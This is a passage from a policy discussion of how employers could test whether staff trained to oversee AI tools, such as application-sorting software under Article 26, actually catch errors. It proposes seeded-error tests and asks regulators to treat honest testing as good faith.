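A weakness of the current rules is that attendance records are easy to produce whether or not a course works. An employer that tests its staff and finds that they miss most errors has created a record that could hurt it in a later lawsuit, so some employers may prefer not to know. Regulators could reduce this risk by stating that they will treat honest testing, followed by improvements, as a sign of good faith.

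Employers could gather better evidence under existing guidance. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends regularly evaluating whether training has met its objectives. The Dutch data protection authority proposes a similar cycle of identifying needs, setting objectives, acting and evaluating, according to SAIG. Neither requires a seeded-error test, but an employer could choose objectives that need one. For example, a payroll office might aim to halve the share of wrong tax thresholds that clerks accept, without increasing the share of right ones they reject.

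Such a test would be especially useful for Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent. Before a recruiter starts overseeing application-sorting software, the company could have them review past applications, including some that the software wrongly rejects even though the applicant met all the stated requirements. Running the test at the pace of a normal working day would also show whether the recruiter has enough time to oversee the software.
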